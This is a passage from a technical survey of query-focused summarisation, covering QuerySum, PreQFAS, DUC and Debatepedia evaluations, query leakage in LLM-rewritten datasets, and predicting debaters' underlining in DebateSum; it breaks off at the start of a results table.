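The first argument in favour scores the same as the objection about lost income. The sentence about the rise in passenger numbers gives the best evidence for the claim but scores zero because it uses none of the claim's words.

The opposite claim, "Cities should not make their buses free", adds only the word "not", which does not occur in the passage as a separate word, so every sentence keeps the same score. Since the network receives these scores and not the claim, RSA-QFS would write the same summary for both sides.

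Real debates have the same difficulty. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, used a debate website where nearly every argument has a rebuttal written for it. They ranked all the other arguments in the same debate, on both sides, by how similar their words were to a given argument. The argument's own rebuttal came first in 30.0% of cases, compared with 7.0% for a random choice. Word-vector similarity put it first in 36.8% of cases, so comparing word vectors, such as word2vec's, instead of shared words would not solve the problem.

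Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured the effect of word overlap more directly. They trained a retriever to find arguments on a requested side, then mixed in scores from BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. On claims held out of training, arguments on the right topic but the wrong side made up 2.3% of the results without BM25, 2.8% when BM25 had a weight of 0.1, and 4.4% at 0.2. BM25 did help with specialised medical arguments, where matching exact treatment names matters.

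Before any such training, 39.7% of the arguments the same retriever returned were on the wrong side, although each request stated the side. A first round of training on pairs of opposing arguments reduced this to 2.0%. The training also raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic, from 5.6% to 12.9% on another set of claims.

RSA-QFS can use any relevance score, so scores from a retriever of this kind could replace the count of shared words. But Sparacino and colleagues trained theirs on complete arguments, and it is often unclear which side a single sentence supports. A reader would recognise "Most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle" as an objection to free buses only if they knew that the policy was meant to reduce car traffic.

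## Ranking sentences and fine-tuning pre-trained models

RSA-QFS let the query influence an already trained summariser, but it still measured relevance by counting shared words. In 2020 and 2021, two research groups replaced this count with neural networks. DUC and Debatepedia had too few examples to train such networks, so both groups used data from question answering, which has large collections of questions with marked answers. One group used the networks to choose sentences, and the other to help write new ones.

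### QuerySum: three stages of selection

Xu and Lapata (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization*, describe QuerySum, a system for sets of articles such as the DUC topics. (Liu, Wang and Yuan later gave the same name to a dataset.)

The first stage looks for relevance. The program scores each sentence by how often the query's words occur in it, and divides the scores by their total so that they add up to one. It then takes sentences from the top of the list for as long as their combined share stays below 0.75:

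$$k = \max \{\, n : r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n < 0.75 \,\}$$

Here r_1 is the share of the best sentence, r_2 that of the second best, and k the number of sentences kept. If the shares are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the program keeps two sentences, because a third would bring the total to 0.85. Xu and Lapata also tried BM25 and another measure that gives rare words more weight, but both were biased towards short sentences.

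The second stage uses BERT to identify sentences that contain answers. BERT is a transformer encoder that Google researchers had pre-trained on ordinary text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. Xu and Lapata fine-tuned it on 62,089 pairs of a question and a candidate sentence. The network processes the two together and outputs the probability that the sentence contains an answer. For example, one question is which family of birds the owl belongs to. A sentence about what owls hunt is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question, so it should get a low score.

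A second version of the scorer reads passages of up to eight sentences, so it can use the context around each one. Xu and Lapata trained it on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of about 130,000 questions that includes some the passage cannot answer. For each word, the network computes one number for how likely an answer is to start there (u) and another for how likely it is to end there (v). A sentence's score is that of the best possible answer within it:

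$$q = \max_{i \le j} \; \tanh\!\left(\sqrt{u_i\, v_j}\right)$$

In the preprint *Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision* (Xu and Lapata, 2020), the program keeps the best 90 sentences from the first scorer or the best 110 from the second. The full system combines both scores, giving the first a weight of 0.9.

The third stage looks for central sentences, meaning those that resemble many others. It adapts LexRank, an older method that works like a reader who keeps jumping from one sentence to another, usually a similar one. The sentences this reader visits most often rank highest. QuerySum lets the answer scores influence the jumps:

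$$\tilde{E}_{ij} = 0.15\, \tilde{q}_j + 0.85\, E_{ij}$$

Ẽ_ij is the probability of jumping from sentence i to sentence j. E_ij is the same probability based on similarity alone, and q̃_j is sentence j's share of all the answer scores.

An invented example shows how little effect a value of 0.15 can have. The query is why the United States refused to sign the land mine treaty. Two similar sentences list countries that signed, and a third gives the reason for the refusal. On similarity alone, the reader jumps from either list to the other with probability 0.8 and to the reason with probability 0.2. From the reason, the reader is equally likely to jump to either list.

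| Sentence | Share of answer scores | Rank score, similarity only | Rank score, answer weight 0.15 | Rank score, answer weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list of countries | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Second list of countries | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The American reason | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With QuerySum's setting, the only sentence that answers the query still comes last. The query therefore has most of its effect in the first two stages, which remove sentences altogether.

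QuerySum fills the 250 words from the top of the ranking, skipping any sentence whose cosine similarity to one already chosen is 0.6 or more. If all words count equally, "Free buses reduce car traffic in the city" and "Free buses do not reduce car traffic in the city" have a similarity of 0.89, so QuerySum would drop whichever ranked lower. RSA-QFS's word-overlap test could do the same.

### Copied sentences, not rewritten ones

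Roush and Balaji list Xu and Lapata's work among the abstractive systems that don't suit debaters, but Laskar and colleagues correctly classify the system, QuerySum, as extractive. Both the preprint, which Roush and Balaji cite, and the published paper call the method extractive, and the published paper leaves abstractive summaries for future work.

Roush and Balaji also objected that such systems train on small collections. Xu and Lapata trained QuerySum's scorers on question-answering data and used DUC 2005 only to choose settings. The system is therefore closer to what debaters want than *DebateSum* suggests, although it selects whole sentences and debaters underline individual words. Selecting whole sentences has the advantage of keeping the condition in a claim such as "In cities where fares bring in little money, free buses are probably worth trying."

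On DUC 2007, QuerySum did better than earlier neural systems and came within five ROUGE-1 points of a human summary. The scores are F1:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the latest article | 33.4 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| LexRank, without the query | 35.8 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| VAESum, an earlier neural system | 42.1 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| QuerySum | 43.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| A human summary, scored against the other three | 47.9 | 14.1 | 19.1 |

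Human raters judged summaries for 20 topics from 2006 and 2007. They rated QuerySum's summaries only slightly more relevant than VAESum's (4.32 against 4.28 out of 5), but clearly better at avoiding unnecessary detail (3.93 against 3.62).

Xu and Lapata also removed one stage at a time from the version that scores single sentences. On DUC 2007, ROUGE-1 fell by 2.3 points without the centrality stage and by 1.5 without retrieval, but by only 0.3 without the answer scorer, which was trained on question answering. On a medical collection with 185 documents per set, where much more of the text is irrelevant to any one query, the score fell by 0.7 points without the answer scorer, again the smallest drop of the three.

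### Turning ordinary summaries into queries

Question-answering data is expensive to make, and its short factual questions differ from DUC's. In *Generating Query Focused Summaries from Query-Free Resources* (Xu and Lapata, 2020), the same researchers trained a sentence scorer on generic news summaries instead. They turned each summary into a stand-in query by blanking out the information around its verbs. "The United States refused to sign the treaty" would become something like "[blank] refused to sign [blank]". They then trained BERT to predict each source sentence's ROUGE overlap with the full summary. The program also replaces words such as "how" and "describe" in real queries with blanks, so that the queries resemble the training examples.

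MargeSum is an abstractive system that uses a second network, also trained on news summaries, to write the summary from the best sentences. It scored 42.5 on ROUGE-1 for DUC 2007, slightly below QuerySum, but raters found its summaries more coherent (3.30 against 2.94).

A drawback is that the stand-in queries have to resemble the queries users will later ask. Xu and Lapata tried to avoid this in their 2021 system, LaQSum, which learns to estimate how likely each word of a document is to belong to some query. When a user supplies a real query, LaQSum adjusts those estimates without further training. Both systems learn what a news summary would include, which is not necessarily what supports a claim.

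### PreQFAS: news first, then queries

Laskar and colleagues released PreQFAS as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2022. It starts from BERTSum, a summariser with BERT as its encoder and a new transformer decoder. For Debatepedia, the training has two steps:

1. Train BERTSum on XSum, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with very short summaries and no queries.
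2. Join each Debatepedia query to its document, and continue training on the joined text and its reference summary.

The first step trains the network to condense a text. The second adds the query and trains the network to match the style and length of Debatepedia's summaries.

Once the query and document form one text, the encoder's attention can connect them in different ways. Laskar and colleagues tried two patterns:

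| Words being encoded | May attend to the query | May attend to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention: query words | Yes | Yes |
| Full attention: document words | Yes | Yes |
| Query-document attention: query words | Yes | No |
| Query-document attention: document words | Yes | Yes |

They worried that under full attention the document could alter the query words' vectors so much that some of the query's meaning would be lost. Query-document attention prevents this with a mask, a table of numbers added to the raw attention scores:

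$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\,(s_{ij} + M_{ij})$$

Here s_ij is the raw score from word i to word j, and a_ij is the resulting weight. M_ij is minus infinity if i is a query word and j is a document word, and 0 otherwise. Minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, which RSA-QFS's multiplication could not do.

The mask made almost no difference on Debatepedia, where ROUGE-1 F1 was 58.7 with it and 58.5 without it. On MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with written answers, it lowered ROUGE-L from 78.4 to 72.3. Laskar and colleagues suggest that BERT, pre-trained with full attention, adapted poorly to a different pattern. The mask may have been harmless on Debatepedia because the query matters so little there.

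### What the Debatepedia score was compared with

BERTSum scored 58.7 when Laskar and colleagues trained it on both news summaries and Debatepedia. Its encoder had BERT's ordinary pre-training in every case, but the model scored only 26.4 when trained on Debatepedia alone and 13.3 when trained on news alone, so the high score required both.

Those comparisons were all between versions of the same model, because earlier papers on Debatepedia reported only recall. The table shows recall for PreQFAS and its predecessors, including Selection Driven and Overlap-Wind, two recurrent networks from 2020.

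| Model | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreQFAS | 58.0 | 45.2 | 57.1 |
| RSA-QFS | 53.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Overlap-Wind | 44.4 | 30.5 | 44.2 |
| Selection Driven | 43.2 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
| SD2 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 40.4 |

PreQFAS had the highest recall without RSA-QFS's excessive length. Its ROUGE-1 precision was 60.3, and the program limited each summary to 25 tokens.

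But memorised summaries probably account for much of the score, as they apparently did for Yuan and colleagues' BART model. Laskar and colleagues used ten divisions, as Nema and colleagues had, and do not mention separating the near-duplicates. Both models had the same Debatepedia examples, so the duplicates alone cannot explain the gap between 58.7 and 26.4. However, a network that already writes fluently may also learn repeated headings more easily.

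*Generating Query Focused Summaries without Fine-tuning the Transformer-based Pre-trained Models* (Abdullah, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models that had not been trained on Debatepedia. The models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 13.3 to 20.6. Choosing the most query-relevant sentences from all seven models' summaries raised the score to 24.8. These scores are only roughly comparable with PreQFAS's, because the study replaced the original queries with topic words extracted automatically from each document.

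### Two ways round the length limit

BERTSum accepts at most 512 tokens, far fewer than the 25 articles of a DUC 2007 topic contain. The human-written reference summaries also cover the whole set, so single articles have no references of their own for training the network. Laskar and colleagues tried two solutions, each time training on two years of DUC topics and testing on the third.

The first solution makes a provisional reference summary for each article:

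1. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained to rank answers, picks the three sentences in the article that best answer the query.
2. Another version of RoBERTa, trained to recognise paraphrases, replaces each of these with the most similar sentence from the topic's human summaries.
3. BERTSum trains on the query and article, with the three replacement sentences as the reference.

For a new topic, BERTSum summarises each article separately. RoBERTa then ranks all the generated sentences by relevance to the query. The program adds them to the summary, starting with the most relevant, and skips any sentence that repeats a three-word sequence already there.

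The replacement in step 2 gives BERTSum human wording to learn from, but the new sentence may contain facts from another article. A network trained on such pairs could learn to add facts missing from its source. Laskar and colleagues' human raters scored informativeness, coherence and fluency, which would not necessarily reveal such additions. Omitting the replacement lowered average ROUGE-1 by one point, which was not statistically significant.

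In the second solution, RoBERTa first ranks the sentences of all 25 articles, and the program adds the highest-ranked ones to the query until it reaches the token limit. BERTSum then trains on this shortened text in four rounds, one for each human reference, with each round continuing from the last. Averaged over the three DUC years, this gave a ROUGE-1 of 42.1, compared with 38.6 for one round with the references mixed together.

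The table gives F1 scores. Dual-CES is a later version of CES, the extractive system that RSA-QFS had been compared with.

| System | DUC 2006, ROUGE-1 | DUC 2007, ROUGE-1 | DUC 2007, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-CES | 41.2 | 43.2 | 11.8 |
| QuerySum | 41.6 | 43.3 | 11.6 |
| BERTSum, news training only | 40.9 | 42.2 | 10.8 |
| PreQFAS, provisional references | 43.5 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| PreQFAS, filtering first | 43.0 | 42.7 | 10.9 |

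PreQFAS with provisional references had the best F1 in both years, 1.4 points above QuerySum on ROUGE-1 for DUC 2007. But PreQFAS had trained on human summaries from the other DUC years and QuerySum had not, so the gap doesn't show that rewriting is better than copying. On recall, the measure DUC used, Dual-CES was still ahead in 2007 (46.0 against 44.6 on ROUGE-1, and 12.5 against 12.4 on ROUGE-2).

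Replacing BERTSum with T5, a larger pre-trained network, raised ROUGE-1 on DUC 2007 to 45.4. BART scored slightly lower than BERTSum, at 44.3, yet raters found its summaries much more informative (4.37 against 3.83 out of 5). So a difference of about one ROUGE point is weak evidence of which summary a reader would prefer.

### Where a claim could enter

Suppose a user gives QuerySum the passage on free buses and the claim "Cities should make their buses free." If the earlier counts of shared words serve as relevance scores, three sentences score above zero: the conditional recommendation (3), the argument about people who cannot afford a car (2) and the objection about lost fares (2). Their shares of the total score are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. The 0.75 limit admits only the recommendation and one of the other two, so whether the argument or the objection is kept depends on how the tie is broken.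 The evidence that passenger numbers rose scores zero and never reaches the second stage. Retrieving whole passages would avoid this loss, since all six sentences fit into one passage.

The answer scorer is the natural place to add a side. Both arguments and objections answer the question "Should cities make their buses free?", so a good answer scorer should rate both highly. A scorer for support would multiply two probabilities:

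$$q_i = P(s_i \text{ is relevant to } c) \times P(s_i \text{ supports } c \mid s_i \text{ is relevant to } c)$$

Here s_i is a sentence and c is the claim. If the objection about lost fares has a relevance of 0.9 and a 0.05 probability of supporting the claim, its score is 0.045. The argument about people without cars, with the same relevance but a 0.95 probability of supporting the claim, scores 0.86.

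Xu and Lapata designed the stages so researchers could develop each one separately, but they tested only question-answering scorers. Sparacino and colleagues trained a retriever on opposing arguments that does respond to the requested side, though it scores complete arguments. For single sentences, a scorer that reads the surrounding passage would probably do better.

Even with a different scorer, QuerySum would need to discard sentences below a minimum support score before looking for central ones. It keeps a fixed number of sentences, so every objection in a short source would pass to the third stage, where the weight of 0.15 could leave it near the top of the ranking.

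PreQFAS could also reward summaries for dropping a condition if the support scorer ranks the sentences BERTSum has written. "Free buses are worth trying" supports the claim more strongly than the source's conditional version, so it would score higher. Scoring the source sentences first would avoid this reward, but BERTSum could still drop the condition when rewriting them.

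## Does the query change the summary? Tests on both collections

A claim can steer a summary only if the summariser responds to queries at all. The simplest test is to run the same system with and without the query q and compare the scores on the same documents d:

$$\Delta = \text{score}(q, d) - \text{score}(d)$$

If Δ is small, the system may be ignoring the query, or the documents alone may be enough to predict the reference summary. In the second case, even a system that can use the query gains nothing from it. Most of the evidence on both DUC and Debatepedia supports the second explanation.

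### DUC topics and their preselected articles

Gupta, Nenkova and Jurafsky (2007) compared generic and query-focused summaries on the DUC 2005 topics in *Measuring Importance and Query Relevance in Topic-focused Multi-document Summarization*. Their program gave each word a weight and copied the sentences with the highest totals. The generic version could choose any sentence, while the focused version could choose only sentences that shared a word with the query. One set of weights used word frequency, and another used the log-likelihood ratio, which is high for words that are much more common in a topic's articles than in those of the other 49 topics.

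| Word weights | ROUGE-SU4 recall, all sentences | ROUGE-SU4 recall, sentences with a query word |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 11.97 | 11.80 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 11.22 | 11.60 |
| Equal weight for all words above a cut-off ratio | 11.95 | 12.20 |
| The same, with the query's words added | | 12.55 |

Restricting the choice of sentences changed the scores by less than 0.4 points, and with frequency weights it made the summaries slightly worse. The best focused version scored only 0.6 points higher than the best generic one, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

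On average, 57% of a topic's sentences contained a query word. Gupta and colleagues then expanded each query with all the content words from the human summaries, which raised the share to 86% but improved ROUGE-SU4 by only about 0.2 points. When nearly every sentence counts as relevant, selecting for relevance excludes very little. The researchers suggested that the articles in front of the assessors might have influenced their questions. They also recommended adding irrelevant articles and using a good generic summariser as a baseline. NIST added such a baseline in 2007, and it ranked near the middle.

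The query seems to have been more useful in 2007. In *Query-Focused Summaries or Query-Biased Summaries?*, Katragadda and Varma (2009) found a query word in only 35.6% of the source sentences. Sentences with a query word made up 77% of those selected by the 13 systems with pyramid scores, compared with 58% of the sentences in human summaries. Across all 32 systems, those that favoured query words more tended to have higher ROUGE-2 scores (a correlation of 0.66). Still, a query word was an unreliable sign that a sentence helped answer the query, since 69% of the selected sentences that matched nothing in the human summaries contained one.

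### Measuring topic concentration

Baumel, Cohen and Elhadad (2016), in *Topic Concentration in Query Focused Summarization Datasets*, blamed the small gains from the query on topic concentration, the share of sentences in a document set that are relevant to the query. Counting shared words is a poor way to measure it, because nearly every sentence in a set about asthma may contain "asthma", whatever the query asks. They instead measured how much a summariser benefited from better selection of its input:

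1. Rank the passages in the set by their relevance to the query.
2. Keep the best passages, up to a limit between 750 and 2,250 words.
3. Summarise them with KLSum, a generic summariser.

KLSum chooses sentences whose word frequencies resemble those of its input. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where P(w) is the share of word w in the input and Q(w) its share in the summary. Suppose the input consists of "asthma" and "children" in equal parts. A summary with the same proportions has a divergence of 0, and one with 90% "asthma" and 10% "children" has a divergence of 0.51.

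A higher word limit lowers the ROUGE score if only a small part of the set is relevant, because it lets in irrelevant passages, but it hardly matters if nearly everything is relevant. The scores stayed flat on all three DUC collections as the limit rose, even when the program ranked passages by their similarity to the human summaries.

The flat scores don't by themselves prove that the query is unnecessary, because the program had already used the query to choose the 2,250 words, which are less than a fifth of a typical set. A more direct test is to compare generic summarisers with Biased-LexRank, a version of LexRank that favours sentences similar to the query. Biased-LexRank was not significantly better than they were on DUC 2005.

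Baumel and colleagues then built a replacement, TD-QFS (Topically Diverse Query-Focused Summarization), from documents on consumer health websites. It has four large sets of 125 to 289 documents each, on asthma, lung cancer, obesity and Alzheimer's disease. The 40 queries come from search logs of PubMed, a database of medical research, and average about three words. Each query has three reference summaries, which medical students wrote, according to the dataset's web page, *Topically Diverse Query Focus Summarization (TD-QFS)* (Baumel, 2016). The Alzheimer's set includes documents on narrower subjects such as semantic dementia, so much of the set is irrelevant to a query about one of them.

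| | DUC 2005 | TD-QFS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a query word | 57% | 28.5% |
| The same, after adding words from the human summaries | 86% | 83.7% |
| Divergence between human summaries and their document set | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Range of ROUGE-SU4 scores | 11.9–13.6 | 15.5–35.1 |

The simple word count distinguishes the two collections, but the expanded count barely does. The difference in divergence may be partly due to length, because the TD-QFS summaries average only about 120 words and short texts resemble a large collection less closely. The ROUGE scores are stronger evidence. On TD-QFS they fell sharply as less relevant passages were added, and the best score was more than double the worst.

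TD-QFS tests whether a system can find the right subject, but its queries don't specify a side. A similar problem could arise with stance. If every article in a set supported free buses, a system asked for a summary in favour of them would produce a good one even if it ignored the requested side. Most Debatepedia passages have this weakness because they support only one answer.

### Debatepedia without its queries

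Laskar and colleagues removed the query from the input to PreQFAS, their summariser trained first on news and then on Debatepedia. They ran the same test on MS-MARCO, the collection of search questions and written answers.

| | Debatepedia, ROUGE-1 recall | Debatepedia, ROUGE-L recall | MS-MARCO, ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the query | 57.96 | 57.05 | 78.39 |
| Without the query | 56.82 | 56.07 | 61.50 |

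ROUGE-1 fell by 1.1 points (about 2%) on Debatepedia, which was not statistically significant, while ROUGE-L fell by 17 points on MS-MARCO. PreQFAS can therefore use a query when the task requires one, so the small change on Debatepedia must come mainly from the data. An MS-MARCO passage may contain several facts, and the question determines which one belongs in the answer, but a Debatepedia passage usually makes one point, which leaves a system little to choose from. By contrast, the articles for a DUC 2007 topic average 10,759 words in total, according to Su and colleagues.

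Laskar and colleagues then examined 100 randomly chosen items and reported three problems:

- 52% of the queries had no relevance to the document or the summary;
- 70% of the queries were yes/no questions;
- 81% had a relevant query but a generic summary.

The first and third figures cannot both be shares of all 100 items, since only 48 queries were relevant. If the 81% refers to those 48, about 39 had generic summaries, leaving only about nine in which the query could have made a real difference. With a sample this small, the true share of irrelevant queries could easily be ten points higher or lower than 52%.

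In one of the faulty items, the query is about the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the document is about NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Query | Has the WTO benefited the economy of the United States? |
| Document (paraphrased) | Did NAFTA cost the United States many jobs, especially well-paid manufacturing jobs? Probably not. Manufacturing employment rose at first, and any losses came many years after the agreement took effect. |
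| Reference summary | nafta has decreased the number of american job |

Laskar and colleagues included this item in their 2023 work on repairing the dataset because its query doesn't match its summary. The reference summary also contradicts the document, a more serious fault that they don't mention. A debater would use this passage to defend NAFTA, but a system would score well on ROUGE by summarising it as an attack.

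Repeated items may also have reduced the effect of removing the query. A model that has memorised a heading and recognises its passage can reproduce the heading without a query. Yuan and colleagues found many near-identical summaries in the training and test sets, so the small drop doesn't prove that the passages alone contain enough information to write the summaries.

### Why the query helped in 2017

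Nema and colleagues had found a much larger effect, with ROUGE-1 recall rising from 13.73 without the query to 29.28 with a query encoder and query attention. Both teams averaged recall over ten splits of the data, so the scoring method doesn't explain the difference from PreQFAS.

Keywords in the query may help a weak model, and the size of the gain from the query encoder is consistent with this explanation. The average reference summary has 11 words, so a gain of 7 points is less than one extra correct word per summary. Naming the subject of the debate correctly could account for that gain. PreQFAS had already learned to summarise from news articles and could usually identify the subject from the passage.

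A query that is irrelevant by Laskar and colleagues' standard can still supply such a word. They classed the query "Does an MBA enhance leadership skills?" as irrelevant to a summary that begins "PhD will not improve" and ends with "leaders", but a network could learn to associate "leadership" in queries with "leaders" in summaries.

The other explanation is that the three models in the 2017 comparison differ in more than their access to the query. Query attention added 8.4 of the 15.5 points, although the model with only a query encoder already had the same query. The attention may have helped the model use the query better, or the extra parameters may have helped in some other way. Replacing the queries with ones from unrelated debates would have helped separate these effects, but Nema and colleagues do not report such a test.

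The evidence favours the first explanation, though the change in architecture probably accounts for part of the gain. When Laskar and colleagues trained BERTSum, the network PreQFAS is based on, on Debatepedia alone, its ROUGE-1 recall was only 22.3 even with the query, close to the 20.87 of Nema and colleagues' query-encoder model. Training it on news before Debatepedia raised recall to 58.0 with the same queries, so the main weakness was in learning to summarise. The missing test is BERTSum trained on Debatepedia alone without the query. If keywords mainly help weak models, its score should fall well below 22.3.

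### Repairing the queries with language models

In 2023, Laskar and colleagues tried to make Debatepedia more useful by replacing its irrelevant queries. They gave ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2 each query with its document and reference summary, and asked whether the query was relevant to the summary. Of the 13,719 queries, ChatGPT labelled 6,435 (47%) irrelevant and PaLM-2 labelled 659 (5%) irrelevant.

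Three people checked a sample of 100 items, and by their majority vote, precision was 63% for ChatGPT and 75% for PaLM-2. If precision here means the share of flagged queries that were irrelevant, ChatGPT correctly flagged about 4,050 queries and PaLM-2 about 490. PaLM-2's higher precision therefore does not make it the better detector. If about half the queries are irrelevant, as the earlier check suggested, PaLM-2 missed nearly all of them.

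Each model then wrote replacements for the queries it had flagged. The ChatGPT version is called CQSumDP and the PaLM-2 version PQSumDP. Both also have a filtered version, which requires at least 75 words in a document and five in a summary, because Laskar and colleagues judged that a query could make little difference to a shorter passage.

To compare the versions fairly, Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on each version and tested them all on the same MS-MARCO questions. Pegasus is a network that Google researchers pre-trained specifically for summarisation. The last three columns give ROUGE-1 scores.

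| Training data | Training items | Queries replaced | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Debatepedia | 12,000 | 0 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| ChatGPT queries, unfiltered | 12,000 | 5,697 | 38.4 | 43.7 | 44.7 |
| PaLM-2 queries, unfiltered | 12,000 | 612 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| ChatGPT queries, filtered | 5,291 | 2,171 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| PaLM-2 queries, filtered | 5,291 | 218 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 47.3 |

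With T5, new queries alone slightly lowered the score. New queries and filtering together raised it by 2.5 points, even though filtering removed more than half the training items. Laskar and colleagues concluded that replacing the queries may not be useful without filtering. The Pegasus results don't fit this conclusion, since new ChatGPT queries alone raised its score by 12.5 points.

When trained on the filtered items, T5 scored 45.7 with the original queries and 42.2 with no queries. So on the longer passages, even the original queries raised the score by 3.5 points, and ChatGPT's replacements added another 1.9.

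The benefit of the replacements is uncertain, however. PaLM-2 changed only 218 of the 5,291 filtered training queries, or 4%, yet T5 scored 1.6 points higher than with the originals. Pegasus gained 8.9 points when PaLM-2 changed 5% of the unfiltered queries. Such small changes seem unlikely to have such large effects. The scores may vary from one training run to the next, and Laskar and colleagues give only one score for each combination.

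People also rated a small sample of the MS-MARCO summaries, ten from each model. Training on the filtered ChatGPT version raised the average rating for factual consistency from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, and for coherence from 3.0 to 3.4. This is some evidence that the cleaned data as a whole helps, but it doesn't show how much the new queries contributed.

Neither repair changed the reference summaries. For the NAFTA item, ChatGPT wrote a much better query, "Has NAFTA caused job losses in the U.S?" The document's answer is "probably not", but the reference summary still gives the opposite answer. The new query makes this error more harmful, because the item now trains a model to give the wrong answer to a clear question.

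### Queries written from the answer

ChatGPT and PaLM-2 were given the document and its reference summary when they wrote each new query, so the query can contain part of the answer. Suppose a passage on free buses has the reference summary "Free buses would help people who cannot afford a car." A model given this summary might write the query "Do free buses help people who cannot afford a car?" A system could then drop the word "do" and return the rest, matching nine of the reference's ten words without using the passage. Someone who had not seen the summary would more likely ask, "Should city buses be free?"

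Laskar and colleagues criticised earlier work for taking queries directly from the words of reference summaries, because this gives the system keywords it should have to find itself. Their own method has a milder form of the same problem. The overlap between queries and reference summaries was 10.6% in the original data, 11.4% with PaLM-2's queries and 15.2% with ChatGPT's.

This makes it harder to interpret a test that removed the queries from the first version of CQSumDP, in which ChatGPT had rewritten the queries of all 5,914 remaining items. Without the query, BART-Large's ROUGE-1 score fell from 51.66 to 46.45, which Laskar and colleagues took as evidence that the query now mattered. But the query may have mattered partly because it contained hints about the reference summary.

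Leaks from the reference summary into the query would be particularly misleading in a test of one-sided summaries. If a language model turned each reference summary into a claim to use as the query, a system could score well by rewording the claim, even if the document didn't support it. Writing the claims before the summaries, or showing the query-writer only the document, is safer.

### Later collections

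Several newer collections avoid some of these faults. *Exploring Neural Models for Query-Focused Summarization* (2021) describes two with long sources. QMSum has 1,808 pairs of queries and summaries for 232 meetings of product designers, academics and political committees. It also marks the passages that each summary is based on, so researchers can check whether a system found the right part of the meeting. AQuaMuSe has 5,519 questions with long answers, taken from a question-answering collection. Its builders added web documents similar to each answer, and they can adjust how similar the documents must be. A strict setting could recreate DUC's problem, since nearly all the text would be relevant.

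LMGQS (2023) is much larger, with over a million examples. A language model wrote its queries for existing generic summaries, so it has the same risk of leaks as the repaired Debatepedia. Liu, Wang and Yuan's QuerySum dataset (2024) has about 27,000 examples, mostly with questions beginning "what", "why" or "how". It is unrelated to Xu and Lapata's 2020 system of the same name.

More recent work targets particular uses. *Query-Focused Event Summarization* (2026) introduces a collection for summarising events and describes WebCiteS, a Chinese collection with about 7,000 human-annotated summaries that cite their sources. Citations would help a debater, who has to show where each statement comes from.

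These collections are mainly for finding information about a subject or answering a question, not for supporting a claim. *ORCHID*, the collection of Chinese debates, is closer to what a debater needs because its task is to summarise the pro or con side of the same debate. Removing the query is too weak a test for such a task, because a system might use the query to find the right subject and still ignore the requested side. Replacing the claim with its opposite and keeping the document the same would show whether the summary changes sides too.

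## Learning from debaters' own underlining

Debate cards come closer to the one-sided task than the DUC topics or Debatepedia passages, because each card pairs a claim with the words a person chose to support it. Debaters call the year's policy proposal the resolution, which in 2018–19 was that the United States government should substantially reduce its restrictions on legal immigration. The affirmative team argues for a plan that would carry out the resolution, and the negative team argues against the plan.

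### The parts of a card

In *OpenDebateEvidence*, Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) explain that debaters used to cut passages out of magazines and glue them to physical cards. Today a card is a few paragraphs in a Word document. The invented card below uses two sentences from the passage on free buses.

| Part of the card | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (debaters call it the "tag") | A sentence in the debater's own words | Free buses attract new passengers |
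| Citation | The source's author, date and publication | |
| Full text | The source's words, unchanged | When one city abolished its fares, passenger numbers rose by a third within a year. But most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle, so car traffic barely fell. |
| Underlined words | The parts that support the claim | When one city abolished its fares, passenger numbers rose by a third within a year |
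| Highlighted words | The parts the debater reads aloud | one city abolished its fares, passenger numbers rose by a third |

A card for the claim "Free buses do not reduce car traffic" could have the same full text but with the second sentence underlined instead of the first. The underlining is therefore a word-level extractive summary that depends on the claim.

*DebateKG* (2023) reports that each debater reads out about 3 to 12 cards in a typical round. The debater reads the claim slowly, then the citation, and then the extract at high speed. Roush and colleagues print a real card whose claim is that biodiversity loss causes human extinction. The source begins "As the sixth mass extinction event accelerates around the world", and the version for reading aloud drops "event" and "around the world".

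Debaters often write the claim first and then look for a source that fits it. Roush and colleagues warn that the cards may therefore omit important information that doesn't help the argument, as one-sided summaries do.

### Predicting the underlining in DebateSum

Debate teams normally keep their evidence secret, but the summer camps where students prepare for the season publish theirs. Roush and Balaji built DebateSum from seven years of the camps' evidence. It has 187,386 cards with more than 100 words of source text each. On average, a card has 520 words of source text, 198 underlined words and a 14-word claim.

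They trained three transformers to predict the underlining. For a source text of n words, the network gives each word a probability of being underlined:

$$p_i = P(u_i = 1 \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here x_i is the i-th word, and u_i is 1 if the debater underlined it and 0 if not. Training raises p_i for underlined words and lowers it for the rest. The summary consists of the words that the network classifies as underlined, in their original order. Roush and Balaji kept 18,738 cards for testing and scored the results with ROUGE F1.

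| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
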